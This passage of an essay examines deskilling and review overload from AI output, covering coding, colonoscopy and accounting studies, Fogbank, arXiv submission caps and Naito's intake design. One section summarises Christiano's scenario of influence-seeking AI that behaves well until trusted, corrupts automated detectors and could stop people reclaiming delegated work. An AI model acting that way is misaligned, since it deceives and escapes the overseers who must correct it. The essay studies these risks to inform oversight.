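The developers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group's score was therefore 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter, though reports of the study often describe it as "17% lower". The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, the skill a reviewer most needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

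How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, published the sizes of the groups alongside their results:

| How they used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
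| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored almost as well as those without AI and were slightly faster. They ran into many errors but solved them on their own. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI also learned this way, since it made more errors and had to solve them itself.

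People chose how to use the assistant, so these patterns do not show that asking better questions would have raised anyone's score. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable people who would have done well anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. The comparison between having AI and not having it is much stronger evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without it.

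The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment does not show whether the gap would last. It also measured how well people learned something new, so it is evidence for never-skilling rather than for skill erosion, the loss of a skill they already had.

Never-skilling is a problem for experienced programmers too. Although Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. Software changes constantly, so even experienced reviewers have to keep learning new tools so they can check code that uses them.

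### The calculator precedent

People have worried about earlier tools too, often wrongly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. It also cites an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This correlation may exist because healthier people use more technology, but it doesn't support the idea that relying on machines generally weakens the mind.

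In *Ascertaining Learning*, an essay on university mathematics, Osano (2026) argues that calculators were safe because students learned the basics first and because a calculator can do only a limited part of the work. It cannot set up a problem or construct a proof, so students still had to learn how. Generative AI can attempt all of these things, and a beginner may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

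Under Osano's rule, "construct before you delegate", students hand over only as much as they can verify themselves. The rule fits Shen and Tamkin's results. But Osano leaves open whether people must learn to do a task before they can check it, or whether this only seems necessary because of how mathematics has traditionally been taught.

A widely cited study of brain activity adds little evidence on this question. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no help. Those with more help showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, and in the first session 83% of those who used the language model could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Margondai and colleagues treat the study as suggestive at most, because a published comment has documented problems with its analysis and reporting. Even if the measurements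 were sound, weaker connectivity during a task might mean only that people were doing less of it. The failure to quote is more relevant to review, because it suggests that people had not taken in what their own essays said.

### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The best-known evidence that delegating work weakens the people who must check it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting these growths, then used it on some days and not others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

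The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it (145 of 648). The difference of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, though the true figure could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

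The study was observational, so something other than AI could explain the fall. The most worrying possibility is that busier doctors may have looked less carefully, much as patent examiners did. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many of these colonoscopies as before. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

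Colonoscopies with AI also found adenomas in fewer patients than colonoscopies had before the system arrived (25.3% versus 28.4%), even though an earlier trial had found that the same device raised detection by about a fifth. Perhaps the doctors had become too much worse for the AI to make up the difference. It seems at least as likely that something else lowered detection both with and without AI, such as the heavier schedule or differences between patients that the adjustment missed.

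Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest in the first three months, which would happen if chance had raised some of those early rates. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. When considering other explanations, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in so short a time. That is reasonable, but it also makes it unlikely that three months of using AI erased those skills. Their own explanation is that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it, which would be a loss of attention rather than skill.

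A larger trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
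|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither that group nor the experienced group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Of the six experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear after doctors stop using AI.

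But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out skill loss. By a rough calculation from the published margin of error, the trial could have missed a fall in the experienced doctors' detection rate from 28% to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the fall in Poland. The trial also lasted years, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss, particularly among the less experienced doctors.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another colonoscopy study, calls it reassuring that doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall over three years of AI use. Pedersen and colleagues caution that the study has the same weakness, because three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

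Aviation offers better evidence that experts can lose skills. Research cited by Margondai and colleagues found that pilots of automated aircraft largely keep their manual flying skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. Reviewers of AI output depend on the same kinds of thinking. But flying differs from reading code or judging a scientific paper, and no study has yet followed expert reviewers for years as they delegated more of their work to AI.

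So far, there is much better evidence that people pay less attention when a machine does the work than that experts permanently lose their skills. Experiments also provide good evidence that people learn less when AI does a new task for them. That could matter more in the long run, because the people learning now will later have to review the work.

An organisation could accept weaker individual skills if people and AI together did better work. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. This is a strong argument for using the AI, but people still need enough unaided skill to notice when it is wrong, and good joint results don't show whether they have it.

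### Practice, friction and accountability

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors keep their skills by regularly working or doing simulations with the AI switched off. They also propose keeping separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. They consider some shifting of skills harmless, since a doctor who spends less effort spotting growths can spend more on examining the whole bowel, and unsafe only if nobody keeps the skills needed when the AI fails. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was a source of hypotheses and called for better trials.

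In 1983, Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on work for plant operators, but nobody appears to have tested how much of it people who review AI work need. An hour a week might be enough to maintain a routine skill but far too little for diagnosing rare failures.

Practice probably works better if people learn what they missed. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved between rounds, which is consistent with this, but the study had no comparison group that practised without feedback. Organisations could give this feedback by planting known errors in an agent's work and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this method for spotting when a reviewer needs a break or retraining.

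They also recommend adding friction that makes people think before they can approve. A reviewer might have to record an opinion before seeing the AI's, or state what an approval assumes. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such designs reduced over-reliance on AI advice, but people liked them less. A company that chooses its tools by user satisfaction may therefore remove the features that keep its reviewers alert.

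Friction could make approval fatigue worse if it applied to every request. Mitchell and colleagues propose letting agents act freely within set limits and present related changes together, so that people make fewer decisions and think harder about each. This seems sensible, but they have not tested it.

Companies could also watch for warning signs, such as reviewers spending less time on each item while approving just as many. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance. It could also backfire, since reviewers who know they are being timed can leave the page open without reading it.

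People may stay more alert when they feel accountable. In 1996 Mosier and colleagues reported two experiments in which students and airline pilots performed simulated flight tasks with automated aids. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check that it was right and made fewer mistakes from relying on it. This comparison was between people who reported feeling accountable and people who did not, so the difference may partly reflect who was conscientious to begin with. Telling reviewers that they are responsible might achieve much less.

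People who are responsible for checking also need enough time to do it. Gaube and colleagues list time and resources among the conditions for effective oversight, alongside clear responsibilities. Patent examiners were still responsible for their decisions after promotion, but they had fewer hours for each application and checked less.

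## When is lost understanding beyond recovery?

People can relearn most things given enough time, so *recovery* here means regaining enough understanding to find faults in a system, and to run or replace it, in the time a failure allows. A hospital may have minutes if a program that sets drug doses fails, while a company may have until the next filing date if a program that fills in tax forms fails. The same gap in understanding could therefore be harmless for the company but beyond recovery for the hospital.

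Staff rarely need to recover an understanding of the whole system. If a tax module breaks down and they can tell the fault is there, they need to understand only that module.

### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold". This is the least understanding that someone in a particular role needs for their oversight of an AI system to mean anything. It has three components:

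- *Verification* is the ability to find errors in output that reads well, instead of accepting it because it looks plausible.
- *Reconstruction* is the ability to work out, under time pressure, how a result came about and which assumption failed.
- *Boundary awareness* is the ability to recognise that a case lies outside the system's limits and that someone should stop or take over.

Strength in one of these abilities cannot make up for weakness in another. An engineer who realises that a system is operating beyond its limits, but can't work out why, can switch it off but not repair it. The threshold is still lower than the ability to do the work by hand. A programmer who has forgotten a language's syntax might still meet it if they can reason about how the program could fail, while knowing the syntax perfectly is not enough.

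Nobody has measured the threshold for any job. Lin and colleagues illustrate it with a diagram in which performance rises and understanding falls, but the curves do not come from data. They leave the question of which kinds of understanding matter for which tasks to future research. For now, an organisation can use the idea as a list of abilities to look for, but not to judge how close it is to losing control.

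They also claim that oversight often collapses at the threshold instead of declining gradually. The experiments on people supervising coding agents don't obviously support this, since participants caught some hidden faults and missed others. But a deadline can turn a gradual decline into a sudden failure. Suppose a payroll program must be running again within four days of a breakdown. Employees notice nothing as the team's repair time rises from one day to three, but they don't get paid when it reaches five.

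The decline is also hard to see in advance, because people rarely have a reason to test their understanding of a system that works reliably. When their understanding seems to collapse, they may just be discovering a loss that took years.

### How long does catching up take?

Suppose a team is responsible for a program that contains 400,000 lines nobody has read. The team can absorb 4,000 lines a day, while AI agents add 2,000. The time it needs is:

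working days = unread lines / (lines absorbed per day − lines added per day)

That comes to 400,000 / 2,000, or 200 working days. The answer depends heavily on how much the agents add.

| New lines a day | Working days to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 200 |
| 3,000 | 400 |
| 3,800 | 2,000 |
| 4,000 or more | Never |

If 3,800 new lines arrive each day, the team can still clear the backlog, but it takes about eight years. At 4,000, the same effort only keeps the backlog from growing.

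These numbers are invented, and real code varies in difficulty. They are also generous, because they assume the team does nothing but read. If other work takes up half its time, the team absorbs 2,000 lines a day and never catches up, even if new code arrives at the original rate. The rewrite of Bun produced just over a million lines in 11 days, which this team would need about a year of full-time reading to absorb.

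People also forget and change jobs. A team that learns a million lines of code a year, but loses a fifth of what it knows every year, can never understand more than about five million lines, because at that point it loses as much as it learns. This limit applies even if nobody adds more code.

Spending two hundred days reading the code may be acceptable while the program works. Once it fails, the team has only as long as its users can wait, so it has to choose the right few thousand lines to read first.

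### An accounting firm without its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. In 2008 the firm started using a program that tracked its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, and calculated how much value they lost each year. The work is difficult because the national accounting and tax rules treat this depreciation differently, and small mismatches build up over time.

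The program made almost no mistakes and produced finished tax reports. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports but stopped checking them. They also rarely used a built-in function that explained the calculations. One recalled, "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself".

In 2015, after seven years, managers withdrew the program to simplify the firm's IT. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. They had struggled to say what the new system should include because they didn't know everything the old one did. In an earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), an accountant recalls that the planners had dropped a supposed "luxury feature", which turned out to be the step that allocated differences between two kinds of depreciation.

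As a result, nobody made these allocations for up to two years. Balance sheets stopped matching, and the tax agency and clients began asking questions. By then, the employee who knew the old program best had left.

The firm hired consultants from the program's maker, who traced the missing entries and produced correct reports. Its own staff opened old client records that the program still displayed, copied its forms into Excel and reverse-engineered its rules. They also studied tax law, wrote manuals and attended compulsory training. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, their skills were clearly improving.

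Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give no total cost. One accountant who had mainly done other work now spent most of her time on fixed assets, and a manager said the manual work was consuming nearly all of the thin profit margin. But the manager also saw some benefit in staff having to understand the figures again.

The evidence comes from interviews at one firm, not from tests of what the accountants could do before and after. At least one of them was learning the manual work for the first time. The evidence is still unusually direct, because firms seldom remove reliable automation and let researchers study the effects.

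The software in this case also followed fixed rules, so people could infer those rules from old results. A language model might treat two similar inputs differently for no clear reason, which would make its old results a much poorer guide.

### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. Production ended around 1990. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to make it again to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles.

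*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency, found that NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

Engineers rebuilt the process from the historical records. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing an article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reports that their product was purer than the original and lacked an impurity the warhead needed. NNSA changed the process and recertified it in 2008, eight years after deciding to resume production.

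The trouble delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year and cost $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop an alternative material and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay.

Lost knowledge was only part of the cause. NNSA had identified the risk in 2000 and made a sensible plan, but GAO criticises it for not carrying the plan out. The new plant opened about a year late, work at the pilot plant stopped for lack of money, and NNSA put off developing an alternative until 2007. One reason for the delay was that NNSA was confident it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. In a review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA had itself warned that this assumption is often wrong.

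NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe for FOGBANK. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency blamed the plant's closure, said that retirements had complicated the work, and described the new material as at least as good as the old. The two accounts can be reconciled, because NNSA had enough information to reconstruct a process but not enough to make it work the first time.

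### What turns delay into permanent loss

Fogbank did not involve AI, and the accounting firm used ordinary software, but both cases show what people rely on when they have to relearn something.

| | Accounting firm | Fogbank |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | The best-informed user left, but other experienced staff stayed | Almost all had gone |
| Newcomers | At least one had never learned the manual work | Production had stopped for about a decade |
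| Records | Old calculations, a manual and tax law | Few, and missing a crucial detail |
| Fallback | Spreadsheets | A pilot plant |
| Outside check | The tax agency and clients | Tests of the material |

When experts leave, they take unwritten knowledge with them, and the people who remain learn more slowly because they have nobody to ask. An organisation can sometimes hire the experts back as consultants, but only while they are available and still remember the work.

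Failing to train juniors does little damage at first, since the seniors can still answer questions. It becomes serious when the seniors retire, perhaps twenty years after the company stopped hiring beginners, because nobody is left to teach the next generation and training has to start from records.

*AI writes the records for other AI.* An agent may log every command it runs without recording why anyone wanted the result. If the log has ten million entries, people may also need an AI system to find anything in it. Lin and colleagues warn of "structural forgetting" when institutions stop documenting the reasons for their decisions and defer to AI output. More detailed logs won't solve this if they still leave out the reasons.

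*The manual fallback disappears.* NNSA dismantled its plant, but a fallback can also disappear while every tool is still in place, because the volume of work has grown. If a team once handled 200 cases a week and AI has raised the volume to 20,000, the team can handle only 1% of the work when the AI fails, even if it still knows how to do it.

*Every tool for inspecting the system is itself AI.* This is probably the most serious of the five, because it leaves people with no way to know whether a recovery has worked. If NNSA rebuilt a process badly, it could test the result and try again. The accountants discovered the missing allocations because the books did not balance. If the AI that runs a system and the AI that inspects it share a blind spot, a failed repair may look the same as a successful one.

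These mechanisms reinforce one another. An organisation that has lost its experts has more reason to let AI write the records, and if those records are unreadable, training a replacement for the next expert who leaves takes longer. Each mechanism alone mostly adds time and cost. NNSA came close to losing the experts, records and plant for Fogbank all at once, but it still recovered because it had money, several years and a way to recognise success.

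Both organisations could also get help from outsiders who still had the abilities they had lost. The accounting firm could turn to the software maker, the tax agency and the Chamber of Commerce's training courses. If every accounting firm and the tax agency had delegated the same work to the same few AI models, the firm might have found nobody able to help.

### Could a whole society lose the ability to recover?

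In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate as an oversight method, describes two ways this could happen.

In the first, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. A police force can measure reported crime and a company can measure profit, but these are imperfect substitutes for safety and useful products. As AI pursues the measures more effectively, they diverge from what people wanted. Human reasoning becomes less able to compete, so people have more and more trouble noticing and correcting the divergence. Christiano calls this a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

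In the second, training accidentally produces AI systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as good behaviour gains them more responsibility. Society eventually depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if a large number failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off such a failure.

The second story depends on people needing AI to solve a problem that AI created. People would try to detect and remove influence-seeking systems. But if those systems are more sophisticated than people, the detectors must also be automated, and training could make the detectors seek influence too. This step in the argument would fail if people had an inspection method that did not rely on advanced AI.

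The first story depends less on the step. Measures could drift from their purpose even if people did all the checking, as has long happened in bureaucracies. But the drift is harder to reverse when people also use AI to judge whether the measures still work.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why delegation might become irreversible, imagining that people had handed their work to 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce would be powerful enough to stop them from taking it back. The first obstacle, a whole civilisation's lack of a fallback, could arise even if the AI employees were entirely obedient, whereas the second requires them to resist.

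Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI system is hostile or that its abilities leap suddenly. Economies have needed people as workers, and governments have needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people influence even where their formal rights are weak. As AI replaces their labour and judgement, institutions have less reason to serve them. Losing influence in one area can also make it harder to defend in others, for instance if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to shape the law.

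Much of this could happen without any AI-created burden, because AI is cheaper than staff. The pattern matters most when people try to resist. Suppose companies use AI to send a regulator thousands of detailed objections to a new rule. The regulator cannot read them all, so it uses AI to summarise them and draft replies. Its officials now have less influence over the rule and understand the arguments about it less well, although everyone was only trying to keep up.

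*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people slowly lose power. The criticism is fair because AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investors. If the spread of AI badly disrupted the institutions that support them, progress could slow and give people time to respond. However, a slowdown would help only if people used that time to rebuild skills and fallbacks. A society that already depended on its existing AI systems could remain dependent even if progress stopped.

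The economist Robin Hanson objected to Christiano's argument in 2019. People have always delegated to agents who know more than they do, such as lawyers and doctors, and Hanson found nothing in economists' research on delegation to suggest that cleverer agents bring disaster. That research gives reasons for optimism, including competition between agents and payment by results. But those safeguards work only if someone can judge the results, or at least find a rival adviser who doesn't make the same mistakes.

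These arguments identify ways recovery could become impossible, but not how likely they are. Christiano was explicit that in a later story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, he deliberately assumed that making AI safe is harder, and the outcome worse, than he expects. No one has yet measured how much a whole industry, let alone a society, could still do without AI.

### Can AI restore what people have lost?

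The best reason for optimism about recovering lost understanding is that AI can explain systems, not just build them. NNSA's engineers had to reconstruct Fogbank from incomplete records, whereas someone facing unfamiliar code can ask an AI model about any line. The model can also write missing documentation, map how the parts fit together and suggest which part to read first.

If good explanations let the team absorb 12,000 lines a day instead of 4,000, its catch-up time would fall from 200 days to 40. Even if agents added 4,000 lines a day, the team would catch up in 50 days instead of never. AI could also reduce the backlog directly. If half of the unread lines were duplicates that it could safely remove, the original 200 days would fall to 100.

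Replacing a system may now take less work than understanding it, given how quickly AI rewrote Bun. A company with an old program that nobody understands, and a thorough set of independent tests, could have AI write a simpler one. But the company would still need a complete list of what the program has to do. The accounting firm lost an essential function when it replaced its old program, because nobody knew the function was there.

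The same difficulty applies to explanations. People who need an explanation of a system don't yet understand it well enough to check whether the explanation is right, and the experts who could check have little need for one. Lin and colleagues argue that showing people a system's reasoning can make them more confident without improving their understanding. Asking a second AI model to confirm the first one's explanation helps somewhat, but both may be wrong in the same way.

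Someone who doesn't understand a system can still check an explanation of it if the explanation makes predictions. Suppose an AI model's explanation is that a tax module rounds each charge to the nearest cent before adding them up. Three charges of 33.4 cents should then come to 99 cents. If the module adds first and rounds afterwards, they should come to 100. An accountant who has never read code can enter the three charges and see which total the module gives.

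After enough such predictions, the accountant should be able to make new ones without the AI. That would be a sign of regained understanding, but merely agreeing with the explanation would not. Organisations could make such unaided tests a condition for continuing to delegate work.

Predictions test only what the explanation covers, so an explanation might be right about every rule it mentions and still leave out the one that matters. Choosing a revealing test also takes some knowledge, which is why people in *Looks Fine to Me* often checked something and still missed the fault. One way to find omissions is to build a system from the explanation and run it alongside the original on thousands of past cases. Any difference shows that something is missing, even to a person who can't yet say what. At the accounting firm, this would probably have exposed the missing allocations before the old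 program was gone.

Fogbank would have been harder. An AI model with the same records could have explained the recorded process perfectly, but material made by that process would still have come out too pure. The model might have suggested impurities as a possible cause, which could have saved months, but somebody would still have had to make a batch and test it.

AI will therefore probably make many losses easier to reverse, especially in software, where experiments are fast and people can observe the results. It helps least when only another AI system checks the explanation. Recovery is also easier while the original system still works, because people can compare an explanation's predictions with what the system does and ask the remaining experts about any differences. After a failure, they may have to test the explanation on a system that is already giving wrong answers.

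## Can the flow of AI output be limited before it overwhelms review?

The most direct stopping rule is to accept only as much work as people can review properly. The accounting company would do this by closing its web form whenever sixty reports were waiting.

Such a rule ignores a report's content, so it excludes the sixty-first report even if that report is the best. But picking out the best reports would use up review time or add another AI system to check. Naito therefore proposes limits based only on things that anyone can count, such as submissions or pages. If an applicant disputes a count, a clerk can recount.

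Rules about content are also hard to enforce. In May 2026 the preprint server arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI-generated text they have clearly not checked, such as text that cites invented references. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reported that research integrity experts welcomed the policy but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale. Somebody must first find the "incontrovertible evidence" that arXiv requires for a ban.

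Banning AI-written text would be no easier. Naito cites a 2023 study in which detectors misclassified more than half of a set of essays by non-native English writers as AI-written. Newer detectors are probably better, but even a perfect one would not show whether a paper deserved a moderator's time.

### arXiv's two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month. The announcement, Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and generated almost 9,000 support tickets. *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026) reports that arXiv relies on about 300 volunteer moderators, an average of about 135 September submissions each.

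According to the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, quoted in Gault (2026), a fairly small share of authors send in many low-quality papers, which take up so much of the moderators' time that other people's papers can wait for days or weeks.

According to the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the cap covers all subjects together and includes rejected papers. If rejected papers didn't count, people could submit any number of bad papers without using up their allowance. But each paper counts only against the person who submits it, not their co-authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the cap by taking turns. Five co-authors could submit ten papers a month between them.

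In October, the first month of the cap, submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with an average monthly increase of just under 3% over the previous two years. One month of data is not enough to tell what would have happened without the cap, but the cap did not stop the growth.

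The total can keep rising even if everyone obeys the rule, because nothing limits how many people submit. At two papers each, about 21,000 people could have submitted all of October's papers. arXiv also wanted to share its moderators' time more fairly, and a better test of that than the total would be whether ordinary papers now wait less.

### Other ways to limit intake

| Rule | What it limits | Who bears the cost | How people get round it |
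|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per submitter | Submissions per person | Prolific authors, good and bad | Co-authors take turns, or each submission gets bigger |
| Closing to strangers | Who may submit | Newcomers | Someone trusted vouches for them |
| Removing rewards | One motive for submitting | Researchers who relied on the money | No need, if they have other motives |
| Requiring a demonstration or fix | Unsupported claims | People who find a flaw but can't prove or repair it | AI produces or fakes the evidence |
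| Fee or deposit | Submissions worth less than the fee | Poorer submitters | They pay |
| Pausing intake | Everything, for a time | Anyone with something urgent | They wait, or go elsewhere |

Rejecting submissions from strangers is easy to automate. Ronacher describes an open-source project, Pi, that automatically closes pull requests from untrusted senders. In January 2026, arXiv took the milder step of requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. Both rules screen submissions without anyone having to judge the work, but someone still has to decide which submitters to trust.

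Removing rewards helps only when people submit reports for the money. After curl closed its bug bounty, accurate reports rose by more than invented ones fell. At the talk that Brockmeier covered, someone from a project that had never paid a bounty said its reports had risen by 600%.

A demonstration works best when a machine can check it, as with curl's automated tests for pull requests. Proof can also come from another institution. In 2025, The Decoder reported, arXiv began requiring proof that a journal or conference had accepted any computer-science review article or position paper submitted to it. This saves arXiv's moderators work by relying on peer reviewers, who are often overloaded themselves.

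A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each bug report and paying $20 if the project accepts it. Reporters would profit only if the project accepted more than half of their reports. At curl's spring confirmation rate of about 15%, the average reporter would lose $7 a report. If curl also paid for ordinary bugs, which made up about 43% of reports, the average reporter would gain around $1.60. The fee could therefore drive away most reporters or only the careless ones, depending on what counts as acceptance. Maintainers would still have to assess every report, and reporters would have a reason to argue with each rejection.

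SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. According to its director, Cohen (2026), the pause eased the pressure on moderators and gave SocArXiv time to write an AI policy. A pause does not reduce how much arrives afterwards, as curl found after its summer break.

### Flow-by-Flow

A cap on the number of submissions gives people a reason to put more into each one, and AI makes that easy. Each submission then takes longer to review, even though the number stays constant. Naito's Flow-by-Flow is a design for preventing this at institutions such as patent offices. It combines a per-person limit, a score, a cap on review hours and a slower route for anything over the limits.

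The score estimates how much work a submission will cause. For a patent application, the office counts the claims, pages and cited references. It divides each count by the median for past applications in the same field, ideally from before generative AI became common. The score is:

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × max(1, x₃)^w₃

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three ratios, and the weights, w₁ to w₃, would come from records of how long past reviews took. If every weight is 1, an application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the median number of claims but a fifth of the median pages and references scores 10, because ratios below 1 count as 1. Without that rule, the low page and reference counts would reduce its score to 0.4. Multiplying the ratios makes some sense because an examiner compares each claim with each reference,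 but nobody has tested the score against actual review times.

The cap limits the hours that reviewers work, for instance to 100 a week. It protects them even if the score is wrong, because it applies to the time they actually spend. Applicants can still face delays. If the applications admitted each week take 120 hours to review, the backlog grows by 20 hours a week and exceeds ten weeks' work after a year. The office would then have to admit fewer applications.

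An application joins the review queue directly if its score is low enough and the applicant has not used up their allowance. Any other application has to take the slower route first, which must meet four requirements:

1. Nobody, human or AI, judges the content there. Otherwise the original problem returns.
2. The route does not use more of the reviewers' time as more people take it, or it becomes another overloaded queue.
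3. Each submission costs a verified person's time, not money. This stops people from using fake accounts or simply buying their way through.
4. No single wait, payment or certificate clears more than one submission, because AI could then multiply submissions for free.

One route that meets all four is waiting in person. An office checks the applicant's identity at the start and end of the wait, then issues a code that works for one submission. The wait is:

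waiting time = T × k

T is a base time, and k is the larger of 1 and the score divided by the threshold for direct entry. With a base time of two hours and a threshold of 2, the application that scored 8 requires an eight-hour wait. A hundred such applications require 800 hours. Applicants may pay others to wait, but each application still takes eight hours of somebody's time.

Eight hours of waiting cost $240 at $30 an hour. That would deter someone from filing thousands of applications worth $50 each, but not from filing one worth $10,000. Naito uses waiting only to prove that a route can meet all four requirements, and does not recommend it in this form.

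### What would it buy?

Naito simulated the design 100,000 times with randomly chosen assumptions and compared it with strengthening review alone, for example by hiring. In the median run, load overtook capacity in year 5 with stronger review alone and in year 8 with the full design. The full design delayed that point by a median of three years, and it lasted longer than stronger review alone in 91% of runs.

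| Assumption | Range |
|---|---|
| Share of capacity in use at the start | 10–50% |
| Annual growth in submissions | 10–27% |
| Annual growth in review time per submission | 10–40% |
| Load that the score removes at first | 50–95% |
| Years until people have learned to evade the score | 5–50 |
| Capacity added each year, as a share of the original | 10–20% without the design, 2–8% with it |

The two ranges for the score are guesses, because nobody has tried the design. If people learn to evade the score within about six years, the design outlasts stronger review alone in fewer than half of the runs, however well the score works at first. At the pessimistic end, where the score removes half the load and people evade it completely after five years, the design lasts longer than stronger review alone in 20% of runs and for less time in 31%. Naito thinks that applicants with good AI tools might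 learn to evade the score in only a year or two.

The limit per person looks more robust. It never does worse than stronger review alone, provided that running it takes nothing away from hiring and training. Where submissions grow by 50% to 100% a year, it does better in about 80% of runs, again with a median gain of three years. Naito therefore recommends starting with this limit and the cap on hours, and adding the score only if submissions become bigger.

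But the simulation assumes that the limit stops total submissions from growing once they have doubled. arXiv's experience suggests that a limit per person may not stop the growth, because more people can submit. An institution could cap the total instead, though it would have to decide whom to turn away, perhaps by lottery.

Even a successful design only delays the overload. In the median run, half of the demand exceeds capacity by year ten, compared with 82% under stronger review alone. By year twenty, more than 90% exceeds capacity either way.

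### When managers control the source

Unlike arXiv, a company can tell the source of AI output to stop. People keep telling Ronacher in private that they are excited about AI's speed but don't know how to keep up with the pace they created. OpenClaw, an open-source project, had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote in February 2026. In projects like this, many pull requests become too outdated to merge before anyone gets to them.

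A limit on open pull requests prevents a large review backlog. In a steady queue, the average wait equals the number of items waiting divided by the number completed each day. A team that reviews 20 pull requests a day and allows 60 to wait has an average wait of at most three working days. With 2,500 waiting, the average would be 125 working days. If agents are not allowed to start new work while the queue is full, they can produce only as much as people review.

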